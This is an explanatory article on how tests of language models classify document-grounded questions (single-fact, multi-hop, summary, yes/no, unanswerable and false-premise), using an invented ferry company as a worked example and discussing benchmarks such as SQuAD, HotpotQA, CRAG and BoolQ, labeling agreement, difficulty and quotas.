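# Question categories for testing language models on document-grounded questions

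## What a document-grounded test is, with one example of each kind of question

A document-grounded test measures how well a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers questions from documents. The tester supplies a text, or a search step finds one, and the model must base its answer on that text and not on what it retained from training. A question asked this way is called a document-grounded question. Much of what people want to ask about never enters a model's training data. *Know Your RAG* (Teixeira de Lima, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives current news and private company data as examples, and attributes the rapid spread of systems that answer from documents to their ability to use such material.

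In a document-grounded test, an answer must be based on the document as well as correct. Suppose a model is given a census table and asked for a town's population, but it ignores the table and gives the right figure from its training data. The answer doesn't show how well the model uses documents. To reduce this risk, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, drew most of their questions from the latest news articles, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

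The text need not contain the answer word for word. Teixeira de Lima and colleagues count a question as answerable if simple reasoning leads from the text to the answer, and as unanswerable only if the text neither states the answer nor lets a reader infer it.

### Three settings

The same question can be easy or hard depending on how much text surrounds the answer and whether the system is given that text or has to find it. Tests use three settings: a supplied passage, a supplied long document, and a collection that the system must search.

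When a test supplies the passage, the model gets about a paragraph of text and only has to read it to answer the question. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) pairs each question with one paragraph from a Wikipedia article, and the answer is always a stretch of words from that paragraph.

When a test supplies a long document, the evidence is somewhere in the input, but the model has to locate it. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about tables and page layouts in PDFs that average 102 pages and run to 1,798. The gold passages, which a test's creators mark as needed for the answer, are whole pages here and make up a median of 1.7% of a document. A supplied document may not reach the model all at once. In this test, the model processes documents of more than eight pages in batches, and a final step combines the findings.

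When the system must search a collection, a retrieval step first searches the documents and passes some of their text to the model. This approach is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In an early example, *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) took questions from SQuAD without the accompanying paragraphs and had their system find the answers in more than five million Wikipedia articles. The retrieval step scored each article by the words and word pairs it shared with the question, with rare words counting for more, and passed the five best articles to a second program that picked out the answer. Newer systems usually split the documents into pieces first. Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*, used pieces of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and passed the ten best matches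 to the model.

Some tests fall between these settings. In one version of *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), the model receives two gold paragraphs and eight distractors that look relevant but do not give the right answer. In the other version, the system has to search the opening paragraphs of every Wikipedia article.

Scores from different settings are not directly comparable, even when the questions are the same. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports two such runs. In one, the models received every article with needed evidence plus 20 distractors; in the other, a retrieval step searched all 609 articles. Only the first run guaranteed that the evidence reached the model. The difference in scores therefore includes any loss from searching, and does not prove that models work better with long inputs than with retrieved ones.

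A search can also fail to find the answer. In *CRAG*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) stored up to 50 web pages for each question. They estimated that the first five pages contained the needed facts for about 69% of questions, and the full set for about 85%. A model that relies only on those pages should decline to answer the rest, however ordinary the questions look.

Many tests include two control runs. In the no-document condition, the model gets only the question, so a right answer must come from training or a guess. In the gold-passage condition, the model also gets exactly the gold passages, so retrieval cannot fail. The names vary; *CORTEX* (2026), for example, calls these conditions "closed-book" and "oracle", and treats their scores as the lower and upper bounds on what a searching system should score.

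### Six questions about a ferry

The following ferry company is invented, along with its ships and its documents. It has three short documents:

- The annual report for 2025 puts passengers on the Halden route at 410,000 in 2025 and 380,000 in 2024, and names the *Sella* as the ship that serves the route.
- The fleet register gives 2011 as the year of construction for the *Sella* and 2019 for the *Torun*.
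- The safety notice requires an inspection of evacuation slides every six months on ships built before 2015, and once a year on all others.

| Kind | Question | Right answer | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Did the Halden route carry more passengers in 2025 than in 2024? | Yes. | The model swapped the two years, or tends to answer "no" whatever the question. |
| Single-fact | How many passengers did the Halden route carry in 2025? | 410,000. | With "380,000", the model found the right sentence and took the wrong year. |
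| Multi-hop | How often do the evacuation slides on the Halden route's ship need inspection? | Every six months. | The model lost a link between route, ship, year of construction and rule. |
| Summary | What information do the documents contain about the Halden route's ship? | It is the *Sella*, it dates from 2011, and its slides need inspection every six months. | With a point missing, the model neglected one of the documents or never received it. |
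| Unanswerable | How many vehicles did the Halden route carry in 2025? | The documents give no figure for vehicles. | With any number, the model filled the gap from a nearby figure or from nothing. |
| False-premise | Why did passenger numbers on the Halden route fall in 2025? | They did not fall; they rose from 380,000 to 410,000. | With a reason for the fall, the model failed to check the question against the report. |

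The answer to a single-fact question, also called single-hop, is one piece of information in one passage. Teixeira de Lima and colleagues add that such an answer cannot be partly correct, which gives question writers a useful way to check whether a question is single-fact. The answer to a summary question has several parts. A reply that gives the year of the *Sella* but omits the inspections is incomplete without being false, and the scoring has to allow for that.

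A multi-hop question needs two or more facts from different passages. No single document here connects the Halden route with an inspection interval, so the reader must use the report to get from the route to the *Sella*, the register to get from the *Sella* to 2011, and the notice to get from 2011 to six months. This is a bridge question because each step supplies what the reader must look up next. The other common form is the comparison question, in which the reader looks up facts independently and then compares them. An example from HotpotQA, the test by Yang and colleagues, is "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" The yes/no question about the ferry also compares two numbers, but it is not multi-hop because both are in the same passage of the annual report.

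The last two kinds are easy to confuse. An unanswerable question asks for something that the documents neither state nor imply. For example, the ferry company may well carry vehicles, but its documents do not say how many. A false-premise question presupposes something that the documents contradict or do not support. The right response to the vehicle question is abstention, which includes declining to answer, asking for clarification, and replying that the documents do not give the answer. Giving a number would be a false commitment. The opposite error is false abstention, such as declining to give the passenger figure for 2025 when the report contains it.

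Refusing without explanation to answer the question about the supposed fall in passengers would be safe but not very helpful, since the report shows what is wrong with the question. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026), a test built on scientific papers, gives the example of a question about the placebo arm of a study that had only one arm. The model should identify the false premise and not make up an answer. *ResearchQA* groups such questions with those that the source paper does not address, and calls the category adversarial. More generally, an adversarial item is one that somebody wrote or altered to draw a wrong answer from a model.

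A question's kind depends on the text supplied with it. If the tester supplies only the annual report, the question about evacuation slides becomes unanswerable. If a retrieval step returns the report and the safety notice but misses the fleet register, the model has a ship's name and a rule about ships, but not the year that connects them. An answer of "every six months" would then match the answer key but still be a guess.

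### How the kinds accumulated

The older kinds of question predate current language models. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), added a question-answering track in 1999. According to NIST's *Proceedings* for that year, the track was the first large-scale evaluation of systems that return answers rather than lists of documents. The typical item was a factoid question, which asks for a short fact. Systems replied with a snippet of at most 50 or 250 bytes, roughly a phrase or a couple of sentences.

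The organisers added two more kinds of question in 2001. According to NIST's *Overview* of that year's track, they stopped guaranteeing that the collection held an answer, and a system could return "NIL" if it found none. They also introduced a list task, in which systems had to assemble an answer from instances scattered over several documents.

SQuAD, released in 2016, tested reading without search. Crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, and could see the paragraph while writing each question. The dataset was large enough to use for training as well as testing, but its format had two gaps, which two datasets from 2018 were designed to address.

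A reader could answer most SQuAD questions by matching the question to a single sentence. For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues therefore showed crowdworkers two Wikipedia paragraphs at a time and asked for questions that needed both. For bridge questions, they paired paragraphs using hyperlinks. The article on Radiohead links to the one on Thom Yorke, for example, so a crowdworker could ask when Radiohead's singer and songwriter was born. QAngaroo and ComplexWebQuestions, two other multi-hop datasets from the same year, started from databases of facts, which limited the variety of their questions.

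The other gap was that every question had an answer in the text. A model could choose the words that seemed most related to the question without checking that the text supported them. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD to make SQuAD 2.0. TREC had included questions without answers 17 years earlier, but SQuAD 2.0 was new in that people wrote such questions to look answerable. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty without naming it, and shortly after mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The unanswerable question is what the treaty was called, and the Act is the tempting wrong answer.

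Datasets devoted to other forms of answer followed in 2019. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024), a survey of 52 datasets, lists BoolQ, which has yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, and ELI5, which has questions from a Reddit forum that require an explanation of several sentences.

From about 2023, tests shifted to language models working with retrieved text, and single tests began to combine several kinds of question. The 2023 test by Chen and colleagues has four parts. One part adds irrelevant documents, one supplies no document that contains the answer, and one has questions that need several documents. The fourth plants factual errors in the documents and tests whether the model detects them, so the right answer contradicts the supplied text. A year later, CRAG sorted 4,409 questions into eight types, including false-premise questions.

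TREC returned to the subject in 2024 with a track for retrieval-augmented generation. *Ragnarök* (2024), a framework with baseline systems for that track, includes older TREC questions sorted by hand into seven categories much like CRAG's. Its example of a false-premise question is "Do larger lobsters become tougher when cooked?" Researchers have kept adding kinds of questions since then. ResearchQA began with only lookup questions, and Imran and Solanky added multi-hop and adversarial ones once the lookups had become too easy to show differences between current models.

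## Choosing the categories and assigning questions to them

The six kinds of question in the ferry table describe different properties. "Yes/no" describes the form of the answer. "Single-fact", "multi-hop" and "summary" describe how much a reader has to find and combine, and "unanswerable" describes whether the documents contain the answer. Every question has all of these properties, so it can fit more than one category. For example, "Is the Halden route's ship older than the *Torun*?" is a yes/no question, and it is also multi-hop because the reader needs both the annual report and the fleet register to answer it.

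A test that allows only one label per question loses information about questions that fit several categories. *LiveRAG* (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 895 generated questions about web pages, each with exactly one of seven answer types, including "yes/no" and "comparison". One of its examples of a comparison question is whether two Chinese cities are in the same province, which also calls for a yes or no. The "yes/no" score therefore leaves out some yes/no questions. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) avoids this problem by giving some questions several types.

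### Separating the properties

For multi-hop questions, Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, keep the properties apart. TRIAD is a method for generating test questions from an organisation's own documents. It has three multi-hop types, which differ in what a system must look up and in what order:

- A comparison question names everything the system has to look up, so it can search for all of it at once and then compare.
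- An intersection question also allows parallel searches, but the system then has to filter the results, as in "Who acted in both Film A and Film B?"
- A composition question, such as "What is the capital of the birthplace of Person C?", is a bridge question under another name.

"Yes/no" and "temporal" are extra labels that can go with any of the three. "Is the capital of the birthplace of Person C Town A?" is a composition question with a yes/no answer. Unanswerable questions form a separate category.

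This separation let Brehme and Jatowt compare yes/no questions with others of the same multi-hop type. On a correctness scale from 0 to 1, composition questions scored 0.32 in yes/no form and 0.48 otherwise. Yes/no questions also scored lower in the other two types, with 0.38 against 0.58 for intersection and 0.29 against 0.39 for comparison. Within each type, the share of needed passages that the search found differed by less than 0.03 between the two forms, so the gap must arise after retrieval. The grading may explain part of it, because a model judge assigned the correctness scores and may treat one-word answers differently.

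A grid shows the same separation for the ferry company, with reasoning demand in the rows and combinations of answer form and answerability in the columns.

| Reasoning demand | Yes/no | Open answer | No answer in the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stated fact | Does the *Sella* date from 2011? Yes. | What year does the *Sella* date from? 2011. | How many cabins does the *Sella* have? |
| Inference within one passage | Did the Halden route carry more passengers in 2025 than in 2024? Yes. | By how many did its passenger numbers rise in 2025? 30,000. | Did it carry more passengers in 2025 than in 2023? |
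| Chain across passages | Is the Halden route's ship older than the *Torun*? Yes. | What year does the Halden route's ship date from? 2011. | Which shipyard built the Halden route's ship? |
| Synthesis | Do all ships in the register need slide inspections every six months? No. | Which slide inspections does each ship need? *Sella*: every six months. *Torun*: once a year. | What were passengers' main complaints in 2025? |

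The familiar list has no category for the question in the second row. Its answer, a rise of 30,000, can be calculated from one passage, but no document states it, so the question is neither a plain lookup nor multi-hop. The comparison with 2023 shows that the columns overlap, because it is a yes/no question that the documents do not settle.

The grid leaves out a fourth property, how closely the question's wording follows the document. *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that states the Amazon's "average discharge". One question repeats that phrase, and another asks how much water runs through the river. Both have the same answer, but the second gives a search engine fewer words to match. Questions in any cell of the grid can be worded either way.

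### Why the documents are part of the label

A question can become unanswerable when a document is missing, as with the question about evacuation slides. Adding a sentence to a document can also change a question's category. If the annual report gave the inspection interval for the Halden route's ship, the same question would be single-fact.

Teixeira de Lima and colleagues therefore label question-passage pairs. They contrast this with CRAG's taxonomy, which classifies the question alone. The difference matters for HotpotQA, whose questions crowdworkers wrote to need two paragraphs. Teixeira de Lima and colleagues used a version that pairs each question with one relevant passage, and 53.4% of the sampled questions were labeled unanswerable.

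In a large collection, a label's accuracy depends on how well the designer knows the other documents. A question written from two documents may have a complete answer in a third. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) therefore uses the term "declared hop count" for the number of linked lookups the designers planned, without claiming that no shorter route exists. The label "unanswerable" is even harder to guarantee, because a single overlooked document can make it false. Filice and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of their experiments partly for this reason. For these questions, Brehme and Jatowt skip the search and give the model passages that do not contain the answer. This makes the label much more reliable, but it applies only to the supplied passages.

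### Four classes, and how they change the results

Teixeira de Lima and colleagues use four classes. Three of them, single-fact, summary and unanswerable, match the definitions already given. The fourth, reasoning, covers questions whose answer is not stated in the passage but can be reached by a simple inference, such as working out from a company's figures whether its electricity consumption rose over five years. They have no multi-hop class because each question comes with one passage.

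To find out whether people can apply the classes, they had four annotators label the same 600 pairs, 100 from each of six public datasets. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which discounts matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when one class dominates. If two people each label a random 95% of questions single-fact without reading them, they will agree on about 90% of the labels, but their kappa will be about zero.

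Each annotator's kappa with the majority of the other three was between 0.62 and 0.69, which the researchers describe as moderate to strong. The majority vote dropped pairs without a consensus, so these figures probably exclude some of the most disputed questions.

A language model can label the questions more cheaply, but its errors may favour one category. Llama 3 70B's kappa values were within 9 to 16% of the human values, while the older Llama 2 70B's were about 70% lower. Llama 3 typically erred by labelling a summary question as single-fact when the parts of the answer were next to each other in the passage. For example, "What devices use a USB cable?" is a summary question because naming only some of the devices would be partly right, but the model labelled it single-fact if the passage listed the devices in one sentence.

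Teixeira de Lima and colleagues used Llama 3 to label the questions in public datasets and found that the mix of categories varies greatly. Single-fact questions make up 83% of NewsQA, which uses news stories, but only 16% of PubMedQA, which uses medical research abstracts and consists mostly of reasoning questions. A model's average score on either dataset therefore mainly reflects its performance on the largest category.

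Generated questions can be even more lopsided. Teixeira de Lima and colleagues had Llama 3 write questions using a simple, common prompt from a public Hugging Face guide, and found that 95% were single-fact. The prompt specifies a "factoid question", so the result does not show that models cannot write other kinds. A more elaborate method, which first extracts statements from the passage and then writes a question for one of them, produced more variety but often didn't produce the category requested. When the researchers requested summary questions this way, the labeller classed 14% as summary and 75% as single-fact. The labeller's bias explains part of the mismatch, and some passages contain too little material for a summary question.

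The mix of classes matters because the search step affects them differently. The researchers used a search engine that combines matching the words of the question with comparing numerical representations of its meaning. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how much weight word matching gets. The table gives recall, here the share of questions for which the right passage was among the first five results.

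| Dataset | Class | Meaning only | Words only | Best mix | Weight on words in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | Single-fact | 0.262 | 0.533 | 0.540 | 0.5 |
| NewsQA | Summary | 0.294 | 0.433 | 0.465 | 0.2 |
| NewsQA | Reasoning | 0.194 | 0.379 | 0.379 | 1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Single-fact | 0.818 | 0.852 | 0.893 | 0.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Summary | 0.834 | 0.751 | 0.834 | 0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reasoning | 0.757 | 0.671 | 0.789 | 0.1 |

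On SQuAD 2.0, searching by word matching alone worked better than searching by meaning alone for single-fact questions, but worse for the other two classes. On NewsQA, the best recall for single-fact questions was 42% higher than for reasoning questions, the widest gap in the study. The narrowest gap was 4.8%, on Natural Questions. NewsQA's sample had only about 124 reasoning questions, so the best setting for them is a rough estimate, but the gap in recall is so wide that chance is unlikely to explain it. A team that tunes its search on all of NewsQA at once will choose a weight of 0.5, which is best for the most common class but not for the other two.

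### How fine the categories should be

More categories can reveal more weaknesses, but each one needs enough questions, and people have to be able to tell it apart from similar categories. Fensore and colleagues tested this trade-off with a framework called HieraRAG. They generated 5,872 questions about web pages and used 3,272 of them to compare levels of detail. They split three properties (complexity, answer type and closeness of wording) into two categories, then four, then eight. At each level they calculated the average answer score for every category and the standard deviation of those averages. A larger standard deviation means the categories separate strong from weak performance more clearly.

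| Property | 2 categories | 4 categories | 8 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| Answer type | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Closeness of wording | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.031 |

On these figures, eight categories work best for complexity and four for the other two properties. But some of the spread between category averages must be noise, because with eight categories each average covers only about 40 to 60 questions. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, averages over 55 questions would show a spread of about 0.027 by chance alone.

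Fensore and colleagues also wanted to know whether the finer categories really subdivide the coarser ones. Their coherence ratio compares the differences among the new categories with their joint distance from the old one:

coherence ratio = standard deviation of the subcategories' scores / (|parent's score − average score of the subcategories| + 0.001)

If a category scores 0.70 and its two subcategories score 0.65 and 0.73, the subcategories differ from each other but their average is close to the parent's score, and the ratio is about 3.6. If the subcategories instead score 0.78 and 0.80, they barely differ from each other but both are far from the parent's score, and the ratio is about 0.1. The researchers prefer ratios above 2 and treat ratios below 1 as a warning.

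The average ratio was 1.44 for answer type and 0.40 for complexity. So the property that gained most from finer splits had eight categories that separated the scores but nested poorly within the four above them. The ratio's correlation with human agreement was 0.24, which was not statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether the ratio reflects what people perceive.

Human agreement on the finest labels was low. Two annotators checked the categories of 60 questions and reached 28.6% agreement, counting a match on the parent category as a success. Fensore and colleagues compare this with 12.5%, the chance of an exact match among eight labels. That baseline may be too low, because if two labels under the same parent count as a match, random choices would agree 25% of the time, only slightly less often than the annotators did.

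The experiment used one keyword search engine and one small model, Falcon-3-10B, and scored each answer by how similar its text was to a reference answer. Questions whose answer is a phrase copied from the document scored 0.62, while questions that compare concepts scored 0.77, even though copying a phrase is not the harder task. The scoring method may explain this, because a long reply can look dissimilar to a two-word reference answer even when it is right. The best number of categories in this experiment is therefore weak guidance for other systems, and the low human agreement is the more useful warning. It makes sense to start with a few categories and split one only if annotators can apply the new labels and the scores differ by more than noise.

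Nor does a long list guarantee coverage. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) has 500 questions in ten categories, yet it leaves bridge questions for future work.

### Category and difficulty

A category describes what a question demands, and difficulty describes how often models fail on it. The two are related only loosely. Carmel and colleagues measured difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each system, and a difficulty b and a discrimination a for each question, so that the probability of a right answer is

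1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A higher b makes a right answer less likely for every system. A higher a means the question more sharply separates systems with ability just above b from those just below it.

The 137 questions written from two documents had an average difficulty of 0.09, against −1.08 for the 758 written from one. This gap of 1.17 is real, but the middle half of all questions covers a range about twice as wide, from −2.14 to 0.24, so many one-document questions must have been harder than many two-document ones. For most other properties, such as politeness or the user's expertise, the differences between categories were not statistically significant. All the competing systems used the same Falcon model to write their answers, so other questions might be hard for a different model.

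Multi-hop tests often treat the number of hops as a measure of difficulty, and some results support this. *GRADE* (Lee, Kwon and Jin, 2025) generated questions from news articles and found that accuracy on sports questions fell from 0.68 at two hops to 0.48 at five. But difficulty also varied among questions with the same number of hops, depending on how hard the evidence was to find. *GRADE* measured this as 1 minus the similarity between the question and the least similar passage it needs, because missing one passage can break the chain of reasoning. With OpenAI's o1-mini, the error rate rose from 0.24 for two-hop questions with easily found evidence to 0.57 for five-hop questions with evidence that was hard to find.

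Elsewhere the pattern breaks down:

- In *CrossModalQA* (2026), which combines text and images, three-hop questions had lower scores than both two-hop and four-hop ones, probably because the hardest image questions needed three hops.
- *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) gave 11 models the gold passages for scientific questions. All 11 failed on 21 of the two-hop questions, but on only 15 of the three-hop ones.
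- In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), five models averaged 75.7% on multi-hop questions that spanned two documents and 61.2% on those within a single document.

Two-hop questions may no longer be hard. Models from all six laboratories answered every such question correctly in the easier of two conditions in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*.

A question can also look hard because its answer key is wrong. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, had a language model propose reasons why some questions are harder than others, then tested the proposals on new questions. In a set of school maths problems, about 1% had a reference answer that conflicted with the correct solution, and this affected measured difficulty more than any other leading explanation for that set. The researchers also edited questions to add or remove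 a suspected cause, and the difficulty shifted as expected. Their data cover maths, logic and common sense, not document-grounded questions, but there too somebody should check the reference answer against the documents before calling a question hard.

For these reasons, a designer should assign each question's category before any model sees it and record the measured difficulty separately. Moving easy multi-hop questions into the single-fact category would make the categories look tidier but hide how well models answer multi-hop questions.

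### From user questions to quotas

It is best to start with questions from the people who will use the system. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares 1,851 generated questions about a university faculty's information system with 322 that students supplied in a survey. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and drew on 53 sources, while the generated ones averaged 15.7 words and drew on 165. A smaller sample naturally draws on fewer sources, but the students also concentrated on a few administrative topics and asked about matters that the generator never covered. The choice of questions also affected the system, since tuning on the generated set led to a slower search method. If there are no records of real questions, a survey like this one is a reasonable substitute.

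The next step is to write a definition for each label, together with rulings on borderline cases. For the ferry documents, the rulings might look like this:

| Question | Labels in doubt | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| By how many did passenger numbers on the Halden route rise in 2025? | Single-fact or inference | Inference, because the report gives both figures but not the difference. |
| Which ships does the fleet register list? | Single-fact or summary | Summary, because naming only the *Sella* would be partly right. |
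| What year does the Halden route's ship, the *Sella*, date from? | Single-fact or multi-hop | Single-fact, because the question already names the ship and the register is enough. |
| Does the *Torun* carry cars? | Yes/no or unanswerable | Both, because one label describes the form and the other the documents. |

Two people should then label a sample independently, with access to the documents but not to any model's answers. Calculating kappa separately for each property helps, since some are much easier to judge. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.79 between a person and GPT-4o for labels such as "reason", "location" and "numeric", which the question word often indicates. Judging reasoning demand requires checking the documents, so a designer should expect less agreement on those labels.

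When annotators disagree, counting how often they confuse each pair of labels shows whether to merge labels or rewrite their definitions. If most disagreements involve the same two labels and the annotators apply the others consistently, merging the two may solve the problem. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic social media posts by type of anxiety, with a kappa of only 0.378. The three most common confusions all involved a leftover category, but agreement on the other categories was weak too, so merging the leftover category with one often confused with it raised kappa only to 0.403. In such a case, the definitions need rewriting. Rewriting is also better than merging when the distinction matters to users, as with unanswerable and false-premise questions.

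Once the labels are shown to be reliable, the designer sets a quota of questions for each category. The quotas can be based partly on how often users are likely to ask each kind of question, but a rare category still needs enough questions for a meaningful score. If a model gets 80% of 50 questions right, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. With the same score on 200 questions, it is about 5.5 points.

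DataMorgana, a tool built by Filice and colleagues, generates questions to match such quotas. The user describes each property in plain language, lists its categories and gives each category a probability, such as 25% for questions about short facts and 75% for requests for advice. For every new question, the tool picks a random document, draws one category from each property, and puts the document and categories into a single prompt for a language model. The five default properties allow 64 combinations of categories.

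As properties are added, the possible combinations of categories soon outnumber the questions. The LiveRAG set, which Carmel and colleagues made with DataMorgana, has 895 questions, but its eight properties allow 8,064 combinations. A test like this can support a score for each category of a property, but not for each combination. If a particular combination matters, such as yes/no questions that are also multi-hop, the test needs a separate quota for it.

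More control over the questions also has a drawback. A model judge rated how well the source documents answered the questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. DataMorgana's questions averaged between 0.82 and 0.95 on the four collections, compared with between 0.96 and 1 for questions from a plain prompt. DataMorgana's prompt also requires the document to contain the answer, so unanswerable questions have to come from another source.

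After quality control, the designer has to recount the questions in each category, because filters remove more of some kinds than others. *Agentic AutoRAG* (2026) starts with seven question types, but its selection step left no definitional questions in a final test of 100, and only one numeric question that relied on a single passage. The category labels also need checking. Brehme and Jatowt had people examine 200 questions that had passed TRIAD's automatic checks as multi-hop, and between 9 and 15% of them, depending on the collection, did not need several passages. The designer has to move such questions to another category and write replacements to fill the multi-hop quota.

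## Yes/no questions

A yes/no question contains a claim, and the model has to decide whether the document supports it or rules it out. "Did the Halden route carry more passengers in 2025 than in 2024?" contains the claim that passenger numbers rose. The figures in the annual report support the claim, so the answer is yes. The model doesn't have to give the figures or show where it found them.

Yes/no questions are easy to score because a program can compare one word with the answer key. But a correct answer is weak evidence that the model read the document properly. Suppose a test asks whether the evacuation slides on the *Sella* need inspection every six months, and the answer depends on the ship's age. A model could find "every six months" in the safety notice and correctly answer yes without looking up the age. The same shortcut would produce a wrong answer about the *Torun*, but the tester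 would only discover this by asking about both ships.

Guessing also earns about half marks. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and flips a coin for the rest, its accuracy will be k + (1 − k)/2. Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

corrected score = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5

An accuracy of 80% becomes a corrected score of 60%, and 55% becomes 10%. The formula assumes that guesses succeed half the time, which isn't true of every guessing strategy. If 62% of the right answers are "yes", a model that always says yes gets an accuracy of 62% and a corrected score of 24%. On an unbalanced test, it is better to replace 0.5 with the share of the most common answer. In this example, the formula becomes (accuracy − 0.62) / 0.38, and the model's corrected score is zero.

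Neither version removes luck. On a test of 50 questions, about one coin-flipper in ten will get at least 30 right.

### BoolQ

Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) collected 16,000 yes/no questions for *BoolQ*, mostly from Google searches. They wanted questions from people who did not know the answer, because annotators who write claims on request tend to produce ones that need only surface-level reading. For each question, an annotator looked for a Wikipedia passage that answered it and marked the answer as yes or no. The passages average 108 tokens, so the dataset tests reading rather than search.

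The right answer was "yes" for 62% of the training questions. The best model in 2019, a version of Google's early language model BERT, was 80.4% accurate. The researchers had first trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On a scale where random guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%, the model scores 61%. If always answering "yes" is set to 0% instead, it scores only 48%. To estimate human accuracy, three of the researchers agreed on answers to 110 of the questions. The annotators' answers matched theirs 90% of the time.

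Clark and colleagues also sorted a sample of questions by the kind of reasoning they required. Fewer than 40% could be solved by recognising a paraphrase.

| How the passage settles the question | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38.7% | Is Tim Brown in the Hall of Fame? Yes, he was inducted in 2015. |
| An example or counterexample | 11.8% | Are there nuclear power plants in Michigan? Yes, three supply the state. |
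| Added world knowledge | 8.5% | Was *Designated Survivor* filmed in the White House? No, the filming location is Toronto. |
| An implication of the wording | 8.5% | Is static pressure the same as atmospheric pressure? No, since designers try to bring the two close together. |
| Missing mention | 6.6% | Did Bonnie Blair's daughter make the Olympic team? No, since the passage mentions only the trials. |
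| Other inference | 25.9% | Is the sea snake the most venomous snake? No, the inland taipan is. |

The researchers suggest two reasons why so many questions need inference. People who want a simple fact usually ask for it, as in "When was Obama born?", and save yes/no questions for more complicated matters. Negation is also rare in both the questions and the passages, so to answer "no", a reader usually has to notice that one positive statement rules out another, as with the two snakes. A test writer who turns single sentences into yes/no questions will get mostly paraphrases, such as "Does the *Sella* date from 2011?", and should deliberately add other kinds.

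BoolQ scores have little room left to rise. HyperAI's *Question Answering On Boolq* leaderboard lists several older models at between 91% and 92.4% after training on the task. Wizwand, which groups published results under several task names, gives best scores from about 86% to 94%. Hermes 3 70B, a 2024 model, leads the ten models on the LLM Stats leaderboard with 88.0%. These lists are therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, but even a much better reader could hardly score much higher. If about 10% of the labels are wrong or debatable, a careful reader will disagree with the answer key on many of those questions. The 90% estimate comes from only 110 questions and has a margin of error of about 6 points, so scores of 92% are already near the limit.

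HyperAI also lists a score of 99.87% for Mistral-Nemo 12B, from a paper on a prompting method. Because the answer key is imperfect, a score this high is more likely to come from the evaluation method or memorised labels than from better reading.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 tests, including BoolQ, for saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best models. Nearly half showed saturation, and older tests did so more often. A closed answer format made no clear difference after accounting for age and other factors. A new yes/no test can therefore still be useful, at least for a while.

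### When the text does not settle the question

In the missing-mention questions, the answer depends on what the passage leaves out. One passage says that Bonnie Blair's daughter competed at the US Olympic speed skating trials in 2018, but doesn't mention her making the team. The answer key has "no", on the grounds that a passage about her skating would have mentioned it. That is a sensible inference, but a model instructed to rely only on the text could just as reasonably reply that the passage doesn't give the answer, and BoolQ would count that reply as wrong.

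Whether a missing fact means "no" depends on the document. A fleet register is supposed to list every ship, so if a ship isn't in it, the company probably doesn't own it. But the ferry company's register has no information about vehicles, so it provides no evidence on whether the *Torun* carries cars. Test writers need to decide which documents count as complete, and tell the model.

Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues (2021), in *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, had annotators relabel 2,378 BoolQ questions, with the option of marking a question unanswerable. The annotators saw about 500 words around the original passage. They marked 13% of the questions unanswerable, although BoolQ had a yes or no answer for every one. Five annotators labeled 247 of the questions, and a majority chose "unanswerable" for 19.4% of these. For example, one question was whether US Nintendo 64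 games work in Australia, but the text never mentioned Australia. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the two teams used different versions of Wikipedia.

BoolQ annotators could mark questions as unanswerable, but Clark and colleagues kept only questions with a yes or no answer. The dataset therefore can't be used to test whether a model recognises when information is missing.

A test without a third option also rewards guessing. Suppose the documents leave 13 of 100 questions open, but the answer key has a yes or no for each of those 13. A model that answers the other 87 correctly and declines to answer the 13 scores 87%. A model that also gets the 87 right but guesses at random on the 13 averages 93.5%, although a user would be safer with the model that declined.

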